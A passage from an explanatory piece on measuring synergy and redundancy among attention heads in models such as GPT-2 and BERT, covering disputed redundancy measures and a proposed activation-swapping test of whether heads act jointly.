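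Riedl and Rosas are more favourable to the study, which Rosas also worked on, and they treat synergy as the right test of whether a system is more than the sum of its parts. But they point out that the study's results cover only pairs of heads, because a full decomposition becomes unworkable with six or more variables. Looking only at pairs can miss a great deal, because several heads together can carry information that no pair provides, as with parity.

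*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) tested triples of heads in three models, including GPT-2 and BERT, and found that every triple tested was redundant rather than synergistic. Those heads were in early layers, where Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found redundancy, so the result provides little evidence about the middle layers.

The amount of synergy also depends on how redundancy is defined, which is disputed. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give Williams and Beer's formula, but Riedl and Rosas describe the study as using minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets redundancy equal to the information provided by the less informative source. Van Santen and colleagues prove that MMI gives the largest synergy of any measure with non-negative pieces. Only the difference between redundancy and synergy is the same under every measure. Taking the difference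 between each head's synergy and redundancy ranks may make the results depend less on the definition, but ranks don't preserve amounts, so the order of the heads could still change. Halder and colleagues use another definition, and their figures can't be compared with those for attention heads.

Van Santen and colleagues add that no measure of this kind can establish by itself that two sources act jointly on a target, because claims about mechanism need assumptions from outside the data. An intervention on attention heads could provide some of what is missing. A researcher could replace the outputs of two heads that seem to register who bites whom with their outputs from another sentence, first separately and then together, and compare the effects on the model's score for "dog". If the joint effect equalled the sum of the separate effects, the heads would contribute to the score additively,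 however synergistic their activity.
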